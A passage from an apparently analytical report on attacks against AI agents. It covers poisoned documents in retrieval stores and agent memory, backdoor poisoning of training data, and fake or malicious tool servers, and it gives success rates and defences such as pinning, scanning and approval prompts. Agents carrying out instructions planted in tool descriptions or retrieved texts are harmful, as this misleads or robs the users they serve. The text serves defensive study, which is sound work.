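Added nodes did the most damage on all five datasets, even though the text attacks altered every node's text. This agrees with Theorem 1, but it doesn't settle which kind of attack can do more harm, because the text attacks come from research on small changes of wording. An attacker who could rewrite every abstract at will would presumably do much more damage. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers may not be able to control links and texts in every application.

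*Navigating the Black Box* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an attacker's control over links matters, using two graphs of Amazon products. The added nodes had to carry readable text, which tends to weaken the attack, as Lei and colleagues had found earlier. With five added nodes per target, each with one link, the attack on a standard network succeeded for 73% of targets among fitness products and 25% among history books. When the added nodes could not link directly to the target, the rates fell to 32% and 19%.

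### Do the premises hold for AI agents?

None of these studies proves Theorem 1 for AI agents, so applying it to them is an analogy. The strength of the analogy depends on whether agents meet the theorem's premises.

The theorem needs a recipient that averages what its neighbours supply. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe agents' beliefs with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for human groups:

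new belief = γ · prior + (1 − γ) · [α · current belief + (1 − α) · average of neighbours' beliefs]

The prior is what the agent believed before the discussion, γ is its attachment to that prior, and α is its resistance to its peers. The average may give some neighbours more weight than others. Abedini and colleagues report that this model closely matches discussions among agents from several model families. If so, agents resemble a linearised graph network in an important respect.

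They caution, however, that treating the weights as fixed and symmetric leaves out the effects of persuasive or long-winded agents. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) likewise treats each agent's influence as dependent on the question, whereas in Theorem 1 a link's weight depends only on the graph.

In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) found less influence from neighbours. They let groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted several models to the opinions. The fit improved most when they included a pull towards one opinion, which depended on the language model and the topic. This cut the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%.

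Their fitted weights also imply how much neighbours matter in the long run. An agent's weight on its own current opinion affects only the speed of change, so the long-run share of neighbours is

neighbours' weight / (1 − weight on own current opinion)

On gun control, this figure is about 49% for Gemma 3 and about 1% for Llama 3.1, so the same added agent could have a much larger effect in one system than in another.

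The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Abedini and colleagues let the prior include opinions from training, whereas Probine and colleagues' version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model ties each agent to the opinion the researchers assigned to it. A language model is also likely to have a view on vaccines from its training, but much less likely to have one on a new vaccine refrigerator. An agent without such a view may lean more on its neighbours, though Probine and colleagues did not test this. In graphs, at least, *PEANUT* (2026) reports that models that rely more on neighbours are more vulnerable to added nodes.

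The theorem fits agents less well because its attacker chooses its own links, whereas Abedini and colleagues' attacker controls an agent in the discussion but can't add or cut links. A link may also have little effect on an agent's beliefs, since *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes what an agent sees through the network from what changes its beliefs.

In Abedini and colleagues' formulas, an attacker's influence depends heavily on its position in the network. Suppose one of ten agents belongs to the attacker and never changes its opinion. Neighbours account for half of each honest agent's long-run opinion, and honest agents weigh all their neighbours equally. If everyone talks to everyone, the attacker's opinion makes up 19% of the group's final average. If all messages pass through one central agent, the share is 55% when the attacker is at the centre and 14% when it is at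 the edge, where a newcomer will usually start.

With documents and tools, the recipient's software creates the link. A document's text must therefore both get it into the top-k results and mislead the model, whereas in the theorem the attacker chooses links and features separately.

The premise that an attacker can freely choose an added node's content fits agents more closely than it fits nodes described by numbers within a fixed range, because a supplier can write almost anything in a data sheet or a message. But a language model may give no weight to an absurd claim, whereas a linear network responds to any feature in proportion to its size. Voting leaves the attacker much less choice, since an added agent can only pick one of the listed answers.

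Theorem 1 assumes a defender who does nothing. Many agent systems are close to that by default, because agents tend to accept each other's output unchecked. But an active defender can change the result. Zou, Zheng and colleagues report that most of the leading KDD Cup attacks cut the accuracy of an unprotected network from 68% to below 35%, but took hardly more than four points off the best defences. Chen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a defence based on homophily makes injection less harmful than modification. For agents, Abedini and colleagues propose lowering trust in suspicious participants during the discussion.

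The imitation argument fails for retrieval. In a graph, one added node can stand in for one added link, but in a retrieval store, pushing the best-ranked text out of the top-k takes either k additions or a single alteration. Replacing a text both removes it and adds another, so an attacker who can replace any text is at least as strong as one who can only add texts, given the same number of changes. The theorem's ordering therefore can't carry over to such a store.

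A weaker result does carry over to agents. Zou, Zheng and colleagues prove that added nodes can change some prediction of any model that uses links, provided that the order in which the nodes are listed makes no difference. Similarly, suppose the purchasing assistant picks refrigerator A after consulting one group of advisers and refrigerator B after consulting another. If it consults both groups together, its choice cannot match both earlier ones, so for at least one group, adding the other has changed the outcome. Only an agent that gives the same answer whoever advises it is immune to this, and it would gain nothing from asking. The argument doesn't show how often an addition changes the answer, or whether the new answer is the one the attacker wants.

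## Poisoned documents in shared knowledge stores

A poisoned document is a text that somebody adds to a knowledge store to mislead the system that retrieves it. In the best-known measurements of this attack, from 2024, Zou and colleagues took a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts and added five texts for each question they wanted the system to get wrong. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. The attacker had no access to the retriever in this test.

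Five texts make up about 0.0002% of a store of 2.7 million. But the model read only five texts per question, and on average 4.8 of them came from the attacker.

### Why the size of the store hardly matters

Texts on unrelated subjects score low, so their number doesn't affect the top-k. If the clinics added a million articles on cattle feed to their store, the same texts would still rank highest for a question about vaccine refrigerators.

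Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia texts, almost eight times as large. They used the same questions and again added five texts for each, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time.

The attacker's share of what the model reads is a different matter. If an attacker adds N texts for a question and all of them outrank the honest ones, that share is

min(N, k) / k

With five added texts, the attacker supplies everything the model reads when k is 5, half of it when k is 10 and a quarter when k is 20. The five texts make up 0.0002% of the store in all three cases. The experiments followed this pattern, with the success rate staying high for k up to five and falling as k grew beyond that. With k fixed at five, the success rate rose with each added text up to the fifth and then levelled off.

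The researchers used 100 questions per benchmark, each with a short factual answer, and had GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each. They counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared in the system's reply. This could include replies that mention the wrong answer only to reject it, so they also checked the replies by hand. With the hand check, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2, the default model in the tests. The automatic count slightly overstates the success rate for some models, but not enough to change the result.

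Keeping the retriever secret did not help much either. Attackers with and without full access to its parameters both reached 97% on Natural Questions with PaLM 2, and the attacker with access did slightly worse on the two other benchmarks.

### Being retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. The system has to retrieve it, and the model has to adopt its claim when it reads it. "Believed" is a convenient word for the second condition, though it only means that the claim turns up in the answer. For a single added text, the two conditions multiply:

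P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, given that it was retrieved)

A defence that halves either factor halves the attacker's success. The researchers also tested attacks not designed to meet both conditions, again with five texts per question on Natural Questions.

| What the added texts were designed for | Attacker's share of the texts read | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking high, with no false claim | 100% | 3% |
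| Ranking high, with no readable meaning | 99% | 1% |
| Steering the model, with no regard to ranking | 0% | 2% |
| Stating the false claim, with no regard to ranking | 48% | 69% |
| Both conditions | 96% | 97% |

The method in the second row comes from Zhong and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that an attacker who knows the retriever's parameters can produce passages that rank high for many unrelated questions. These passages can make answers worse by displacing legitimate texts from the retrieved results, but they don't lead the model to any particular answer.

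The texts in the fourth row are the most worrying for an open store because they simply state something false. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts, they took 99% of the places and succeeded every time. A misleading article may therefore meet both conditions even if its author never considered retrieval.

A defence can target either condition. Before retrieval, an operator can control who adds texts, limit how many retrieved texts can come from one source, or change the ranking. After retrieval, the system can compare sources or generate a separate answer from each text, as the defence by Xiang and colleagues does. The first condition is easier to monitor because the system can log which texts it retrieves for each question.

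Checking that a text is relevant does not address the second condition. Zou and colleagues tested two systems, Self-RAG and CRAG, that assess whether retrieved texts are relevant to the question. The attack still succeeded on 77% and 78% of questions from Natural Questions, presumably because a poisoned text is highly relevant even though it is false.

Researchers have studied attacks on the store much more than ways to protect it. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 135 studies published up to April 2026. Of 64 papers on attacks, 42 mainly cover corrupting the store before retrieval. Of 56 papers on defences, only four mainly cover protecting the store itself, for instance by recording where texts come from.

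### One document per question

An attacker may not be able to add five texts per question, and that many might attract attention. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed the attacker only one text per question. They also assumed that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is realistic for most factual questions.

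With a single added text, the 2024 attack succeeded on 52% to 69% of Natural Questions, depending on the model, while the new attack succeeded on 85% to 97%. The system retrieved the added text in 98% or 99% of cases under both attacks, so the difference comes almost entirely from how often the model adopted the claim once it had the text. With GPT-4o, for example, that rate was about 53% for the 2024 attack and about 91% for the stronger version of the new one.

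This result complicates the rule that the attacker's share of the top-k texts decides the outcome. The attacker supplied one text in five, and the success rate stayed about the same when the researchers raised k to 30, which cut the attacker's share to one in thirty. A model that reads all its sources together may give one of them far more weight than the rest, whereas a single text would have little effect on a model that went with the majority. Raising k is therefore a weak defence on its own, even though it worked against the 2024 attack.

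*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also allowed one document per question. The table compares the three studies, which all used the same three benchmarks. The results shown for Zou and colleagues are from attacks made without access to the retriever.

| Study | Added texts per question | Models | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA-2, Vicuna | 88–99% |
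| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 84–98% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 4B | 61–91% |

The newest study, by Lu and colleagues, has the lowest attack success rates, but it used small models and tiny stores, so its results are not evidence that systems have become safer. For each benchmark, the researchers kept only the honest passages associated with their 100 questions, which left 115 to 127 passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, a benchmark built from web pages.

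These sizes come to roughly one unpoisoned passage per question in the first store, two in the second and 91 in the third. The attack succeeded 86–91%, 74–80% and 61–63% of the time, respectively, so it did worse where there was more unpoisoned material on each question. This is only a hint that such material weakens the attack, because the benchmarks differ in other ways too, but it fits what happened when a journalist tried something similar on the open web.

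### The BBC's hot-dog test

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. By his account, quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), every word was a lie. The page cited a nonexistent championship in South Dakota and ranked Germain first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had given him permission.

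Less than 24 hours later, Germain asked several AI assistants about the best hot-dog-eating technology journalists. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results repeated the claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers mentioned that the page might be a joke, so he added a statement that it was not satire. For a while, the assistants seemed to take the page more seriously.

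It is unclear why Claude gave a different answer. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* suggests that it was either more discerning or slower to pick up the page. Either of the two conditions may have failed, since Claude may have read the page and rejected it, or never retrieved it. If it never retrieved the page, its answer is not evidence of how well it judges sources.

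In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain tells his interviewer, Pierre-Louis, that Google and OpenAI said they knew about the problem and were working on it. Gizmodo later repeated the question in both companies' products. Google's overview now answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first produced a list of hypothetical champions. When pressed for real information, it described Germain's title as fake and linked to his page and to later posts about it.

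These answers may have improved without any repair, because the BBC and others had by then written about the experiment and a search would also find articles exposing the hoax. Germain had also published a page about invented traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for these officers during the interview, Google's AI Overview still presented them as real.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page naming herself the champion, but the assistant that she or Germain consulted still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though he called it untrue in the BBC article. If he is right, debunking a false claim can help it rank, and a later page faces competition that the first page did not have.

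In May 2026, Google reworded its spam policy. Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* that the opening definition, which already covered techniques that deceive users or push content up the rankings, now also covers attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Google Search. Google uses automated systems and human review to find offending sites, and may rank them lower or remove them from its results. In *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, Ticong (2026) connects the new wording with the BBC's findings, though Google says it only clarifies rules it already enforced.

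The policy gives businesses a reason to be careful, since they have a site and a reputation to lose. It protects less against someone who can abandon one website and open another, and it does not protect a store that Google does not run, such as the clinics'.

Some businesses already do in earnest what Germain did as a joke. He found AI answers that repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Landymore reports in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* that Google's AI results on the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on paid press releases. Germain also told Pierre-Louis about a study of questions that ask for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. The maker of refrigerator C could publish a similar ranking and might not consider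 it dishonest.

### How thin coverage helps a false page

Germain chose a subject nobody else had written about. Gizmodo notes that Google's search data for it is a flat line. Researchers call such a subject a data void, meaning that reliable sources offer little or nothing on it.

A void makes both conditions easier to meet, because the false page has no good sources to outrank and no other retrieved text contradicts it. Germain advises relying on AI for common knowledge such as Plato's main ideas, where many sources agree, but not for product recommendations, recent news or local businesses.

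Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, studied this on a more serious subject. Earlier that year, the company NewsGuard had reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suspected that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions, four times each in two countries, collecting 416 answers.

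Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda websites in 34 answers, almost all from Copilot. Fourteen of these answers were to NewsGuard's narrow questions, 20 were to similar questions that the researchers wrote to match particular Pravda stories, and none were to the three questions about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked.

Of the 34 answers in this study that cited a Pravda website, only four used it to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third presented it as one side of conflicting reports. That is milder than repeating a falsehood, though a reader might still think the matter was open.

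Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable information explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does. The two explanations are compatible. A gap explains why a chatbot finds a Pravda page, but somebody still had to write the page, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create gaps on purpose. Gaps are where an injection-only attacker can add material with the least effort.

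They also argue that ordinary users are unlikely to run into such content, because finding it takes a very specific question on a poorly covered subject. This is less reassuring for agents than for people who chat about the news, because agents routinely make specific queries. For example, when the purchasing assistant searches for a vaccine refrigerator, the manufacturer may have written everything available about one that came out last month.

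Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini assess the top five encyclopaedia texts retrieved for each of 50 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, without any attack. For most questions, fewer than three of the five were relevant. Even in a store of millions of texts, many questions therefore depend on one or two good ones.

### Memories that fill up through use

An agent's own memory can also be sparse. In a study by Dong and colleagues, attackers succeeded more often at planting entries in memory through ordinary questions than at using them to attack other users later. An attack can still fail after planting because the agent must retrieve the entry for the victim's request and follow it.

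Xu and colleagues list this attack with two others, AgentPoison and MemoryGraft, which also plant records that influence what an agent later retrieves, plans or does. They point out that such content persists across sessions. The attacker therefore need not be present when a planted entry misleads someone days later.

Memory differs from a document store in ways that probably favour the attacker. An agent records how it handled an earlier case so that it can do the same again, which may make the second condition easier to meet. A memory is also likely to hold few records of any unusual task. If the clinics' assistants have bought a vaccine refrigerator only twice, the top-k will have room for both records and the attacker's. An operator could test the effect of memory by running each task with and without the stored entries, but operators will seldom do this for an assistant in daily use.

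### How poisoned training data differs

The speed of the effect in the BBC test suggests that it came from retrieval, although Schneier presents the test under the heading of training data. A new page can influence a search within hours, but it can influence a model's training only when a developer next trains on newly collected text. Landymore also explains that the assistants searched the web for something their training data did not contain.

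Researchers have also found that an attacker's share of the text hardly matters in training. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text that included a small number of poisoned documents. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

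That is close to the attacker's 0.0002% share of the store in the 2024 retrieval test, but the similarity is a coincidence. In retrieval, a constant number of poisoned documents is enough because the model reads only the top k texts. In training, the model learns from all the documents, including the poisoned ones. Experiments found that a near-constant number is still enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but this might not hold for much larger ones.

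The two attacks also differ in effect and reach. The training study produced a malfunction in response to a rare phrase. It did not show that 250 documents could train a model to state that refrigerator C needs no servicing, a claim that ordinary training texts might contradict. A poisoned document in a store can introduce that kind of claim, but it affects only systems that search the store, and only on questions for which the document ranks high. Poisoned training data reaches everyone who uses the model.

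Dilution is a weak defence in both cases. A developer who adds more clean text, or an operator who adds more legitimate documents on other subjects, lowers the attacker's percentage without lowering the risk by much. Legitimate documents on the same subject are more useful. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that adds correct information to what the model reads. It cut the 2024 attack's success rate from 69% to 14% when the attacker used one text per question, but Zhang and colleagues' own attack still succeeded against it about 80% of the time.

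### Objections to the experiments

All these success rates assume that the poisoned text is already in the store. Lu and colleagues say openly that they did not examine whether real systems grant such access. A figure of 97% thus describes what happens after admission, and the overall risk also depends on how likely admission is:

P(attack succeeds) = P(admitted) × P(success, once admitted)

The first factor, an outsider's chance of getting a document into the store, may be close to zero in a closed archive and close to one in a store that collects web pages, as Germain's page showed. The experiments therefore give a fair idea of how much depends on controlling admission, though they are a poor guide to how often attacks occur.

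Another objection is that the benchmarks ask for a name, a date or a place, which makes the answers easy to score but leaves out much of what people use AI for. An attacker might find it harder to distort a ten-page comparison of refrigerators than a one-word answer. But such a comparison usually ends by recommending one product, and that recommendation has the same form as a benchmark answer.

The benchmarks may understate the danger for new subjects, such as a product released after a model was trained. Most of their questions cover established facts that a model could have learned in training, and the models often repeated the false answer anyway. For a new product, the model has no training data to counter a false text.

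Agents that search several times are harder to mislead than systems that search once. Zou and colleagues tested an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching until it is ready to answer. The attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for the system that searches once. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, so the attacker cannot predict what it will look for. But rewording the question does not help much by itself. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions before the search, the attack on Natural Questions still succeeded 87% of the time.

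The most serious objection is that none of the three studies tested a frontier model from 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models in the 2026 study by Lu and colleagues have at most eight billion parameters. Current frontier models may be better at noticing that a source is dubious or contradicts others, and they can run further searches to check a claim.

Among earlier models, however, newer ones were not steadily better at resisting the attack. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the stronger version of the one-text attack on Natural Questions succeeded 90% of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 94% with GPT-4 Turbo and 89% with the later GPT-4o. The BBC test is more recent and used products that the public was using in February 2026, but it asked only a few questions, on a subject with no competing sources. A more informative test would ask current models about subjects with many sources and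 subjects with few, and record separately whether each model retrieved the false text and whether it repeated the claim.

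## Fake tools and tool servers

A poisoned document can affect the model only if the system retrieves it. A tool's description, written by its supplier, usually reaches the model sooner, because the application loads it when connecting to the tool server, often before the user has asked for anything. Many tool servers also run on the user's computer, so installing or starting one runs the supplier's code there.

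Suppose a clinic connects its purchasing assistant to a fake server for ordering medical equipment. The assistant may pick the fake ordering tool over an honest one and give it the clinic's payment details. The fake tool's description may also change how the assistant uses its other tools, such as email, even if the assistant never calls the fake one. The server may also steal passwords from the clinic's computer as soon as it starts, whatever the assistant does next. A defence against one of these harms may not prevent the others.

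### When the agent picks the fake tool

Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, measured how often an agent picks a fake tool when its list of 10 or 20 tools also contains an honest one for the same task. Their attacker had no access to the agent, its users' requests or its exact list of tools. The attacker prepared the fake descriptions in advance, using Qwen3 8B to write and revise them and Llama 3.3 70B to stand in for the agent.

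When Llama 3.3 70B also ran the agent in the final test, it chose the fake tool in 89% and 88% of cases on two benchmarks with 10 tools, and in 80% on both with 20 tools. Four models not used in the preparation chose it in 74% to 92% of cases with 10 tools, and GPT-5 had the highest rate. The newest model in the test, Qwen3.8 27B, chose it in 75% of cases on both benchmarks.

The baseline for these figures is 50%, because an agent with no preference between two tools for the same task would pick the fake one half the time. An earlier method that borrowed from advertising did no better than chance, with 43% and 45% on the same two benchmarks, while the new one shifted the choice a great deal.

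A simple rule gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose an agent chooses among suitable tools in proportion to a weight, with a weight of 1 for each honest tool and w for each fake one. With m fake tools and h honest ones,

P(the agent picks a fake tool) = mw / (mw + h)

A rate of 89% with one tool of each kind implies that w is about 8. The rule then predicts 73% when one fake tool competes with three honest tools that fit the request, and 96% when three fake tools compete with one honest tool. Dai and colleagues measured 76% and 95%. The close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a few more honest competitors would not protect the purchasing assistant, and that an attacker gains from listing the same tool several times.

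A longer list helps less than the drop from 89% to 80% suggests. Without any attack, the models chose the correct tool 81.7% of the time from 10 tools and 62.5% from 40. In some of the cases the attacker lost, the models may therefore have chosen an unsuitable tool instead of the honest one.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, used much simpler fakes and also found that agents rely on tool descriptions. They set added tools against four existing ones and ran each test 10 times. Agents chose tools described as replacements in 80% to 100% of runs, and tools described as the best option in 50% to 90%. With only 10 runs per test, an observed 80% is compatible with a true rate between about 44% and 97%. The 50% result is what an agent with no preference would produce.

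Neither experiment shows what happens after an agent chooses a tool. Dai and colleagues wrote only tool descriptions and built no harmful tools. A counterfeit mail server from 2025 gives an idea of the possible damage.

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported that a developer had copied the code of Postmark's official tool server and published it under the same name on npm, a public store of software packages. The copy worked, but from version 1.0.16 on, it also sent the developer a blind copy of every email. Koi calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

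Koi describes a package that developers had come to trust over 15 harmless versions. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (ThaiCERT, 2025) dates the package's release to 15 September and the harmful version to 17 September, so that trust had only about two days to develop. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in active use, which it took to mean 300 organisations and 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Nobody has confirmed those figures. The developer deleted the package after Koi contacted him, but copies already installed kept running.

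Postmark told The Stack that it had nothing to do with the package and had not yet published its own server on npm. The counterfeit therefore had no official package to compete with there, much as Germain's hot-dog page had no competing sources. Here people chose to install the package, and their agents then used the tool they had.

### When a description affects other tools

A fake tool's description can influence an agent even if the agent never calls the tool. The largest test of this, *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), used 45 real tool servers with 353 tools. In each case, the researchers added one fake tool to a server's genuine list, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded its next call. An attack counted as successful only if the agent used a genuine tool to carry out the instructions in the fake tool's description. The paper reports 1,348 cases, but its breakdown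 by type adds up to 1,497.

Across 20 model settings, the attack succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average. The rate was 72.8% for o1-mini, 70.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% for one version of Qwen3. Attacks that changed a detail of a tool call the user wanted, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. Attacks that led the agent to call a different tool succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user had asked for the fake tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when the user had asked for something else.

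Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to mislead because they follow instructions better. Their results for Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning step, only partly support this.

| Model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
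| Qwen3 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning made every version much more vulnerable, but model size had no consistent effect. The largest model did better than the 32B model in both columns. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

The agents almost never recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually ignored the description. In 18.9% of the failures, the agent called the fake tool itself. The researchers counted these cases as failures because they were looking for attacks that leave no such trace, but the outcome could be just as bad for a user as a successful attack.

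However, the attack's success depends heavily on how the description is worded. An older benchmark placed its instructions in tool results. When those instructions were put in tool descriptions instead, they succeeded at most 0.1% of the time on Qwen3 8B. The 36.5% average therefore applies to descriptions written for this purpose, not to any instruction placed in a description.

Guo and colleagues trace such effects to the shared context, where the model reads all tool descriptions together. In their tests, an added tool changed the behaviour of one honest tool in eight of ten runs and of another in seven of ten. When a user asked an agent to write a new tool similar to an added one, the agent copied a harmful feature from the added tool in 70% of runs. The new tool would remain even if somebody later removed the original.

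### When the server runs code at launch

The harm a tool server does at launch doesn't depend on the model. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides a tool server into six components, including its configuration, its start-up code and its tools, and derives 12 categories of attack from them. The researchers built one test server for each category and ran it 15 times on each combination of application and model they tested. Six of the twelve servers, including the one with harmful start-up code, succeeded on all ten combinations. The applications were Claude Desktop, Cursor and one the researchers set up themselves, and the models included Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

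Harmful start-up code ran in all 150 trials. It ran before the model had anything to decide, so no model, however capable, could have refused it. The risk to the user's computer comes from local servers, because a remote server's start-up code runs on the supplier's machine. Most applications also restart a local server each time they open, without asking the user again, which gives the code another chance to run.

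On 26 November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported a campaign that used two fake tool servers on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), the servers were presented as a way for AI assistants to check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. When an assistant started either server, the server installed one program that stole passwords and wallet data and another that replaced copied wallet addresses with the attacker's. This began before the assistant called any tool.

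The two servers belonged to a group of 36 fake projects, most of which had nothing to do with MCP. The attacker's wallets had received about $49,900 since February across the whole operation, so the tool servers may account for little of it. Fake approval made the projects look popular. Of the 1,319 accounts that had engaged with them, 1,222 appeared to come from mass registration. One project ranked first in 18 of the 54 GitHub searches that Apiiro tried. GitHub had removed 17 of the projects by the day of the report, but the operation was still adding new ones two days later.

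Some packages act even earlier. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of software risks, describes an npm package whose name resembles that of the official GitHub tool server. It ran its code during installation, so users who installed it were affected even if they never started it.

The security company Island found more than 800 malicious GitHub projects that posed as tool servers or agent skills, and more than 600 listings of them in public AI catalogues. The wave peaked in April 2026. Another company, Straiker, found a counterfeit of a server for health data from Oura rings. The attackers had given it fake contributors and got it into public registries.

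### What approval prompts can stop

Asking the user to approve each tool call, as many applications do, would not have stopped the counterfeit Postmark server. The approval prompt could have shown the correct recipient, subject and text, but the server's code added the blind copy after the user had approved the call.

A prompt before each tool call also would not have stopped the servers that Apiiro found, because the attack doesn't depend on a tool call, as ThreatRoundup points out. A prompt before the server first launches would come in time, but users might still approve it, since they had just decided to install the server and had thousands of fake signs of activity to reassure them. The prompt might help more if it showed which files and accounts the server could reach.

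Approval prompts are most useful against tool descriptions that affect other tools, because the harmful step is a visible call to a genuine tool. If the purchasing assistant tries to open a file of passwords while ordering a refrigerator, an attentive manager can refuse. A changed email address is much easier to miss, because the tool is the right one and only one detail is wrong. Attacks of this type also worked best in the tests by Wang and colleagues. They recorded the agents' calls without asking a person to approve them, so their results don't show how many harmful calls a person would have caught.

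The application also has to ask for confirmation at the right times. Guo and colleagues found that agents could read, add and change files without confirmation, but needed it to delete a file or run code. This protects better against accidents than against theft, which only requires reading a file.

Some prompts display the tool's description, which might help a user reject a fake tool before the first call. Dai and colleagues asked people to rank six descriptions of a tool from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). Two cruder kinds of fake received average ranks of 2.57 and 2.68. The new, more careful fakes averaged 4.00, almost the same as honest descriptions at 4.03, even though the researchers had told participants to look for suspicious wording. A manager who approves dozens of calls a day will probably look less closely than the participants did.

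### Pinning, scanning and isolation

An operator can guard against later changes by pinning a tool's description. The software computes a hash of the approved text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. It then accepts the tool only if

H(current description) = H(approved description)

where H is the hash function. The check should cover the tool's name and input schema too, because the model also reads those. It catches practically every change to the pinned text, which makes it a good defence against a supplier who rewrites a description after approval. It also raises an alarm at every honest update, and somebody has to decide which kind it is.

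Pinning a tool's description doesn't help if the description was misleading from the start, as it was for all the fakes in the tests by Dai and Wang and their colleagues. According to Koi, version 1.0.16 of the Postmark counterfeit added one line of code and changed nothing else, so pinning the description would have missed that too. Pinning the whole package would have kept earlier users on a harmless version, but it would not have helped anyone who first installed version 1.0.16. With a remote server, the user's software never receives the code, so it can't compute the code's hash.

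Scanners look for signs of an attack before a user relies on a tool. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten for each of their categories, and used them to test two popular scanners: mcp-scan, which mainly examines tool descriptions, and AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code and configuration. Dai and colleagues tested five scanners on descriptions alone. The table shows the results most relevant to descriptions and start-up code.

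| Study | What the researchers scanned | Scanner | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Misleading tool descriptions | mcp-scan | 4 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Misleading tool descriptions | AI-Infra-Guard | 4 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful start-up code | mcp-scan | 0 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmful start-up code | AI-Infra-Guard | 10 of 10 |
| Dai and colleagues | Crude fakes with an obvious marker | Five scanners | 4–100% |
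| Dai and colleagues | The new fakes | Five scanners | 0–4% |

Scanning descriptions works against careless attackers. Three of the five scanners caught every fake with the obvious marker, but no scanner caught more than 4.25% of the new ones. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection rate as low as 0.3% for descriptions adapted to a detector. Low detection rates are hardly surprising for the first harm, because a good fake description may contain nothing false or unusual, and the fault is in the tool's code or its supplier's intentions.

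Scanning code looks more promising, at least against harm at launch. However, the ten detected servers used only seven pieces of harmful start-up code between them, and real attackers will try harder to hide theirs. The scanner also has to be run on the server. Scanners that check the package stores would have missed the projects that Apiiro found, because those were on GitHub and not in the stores.

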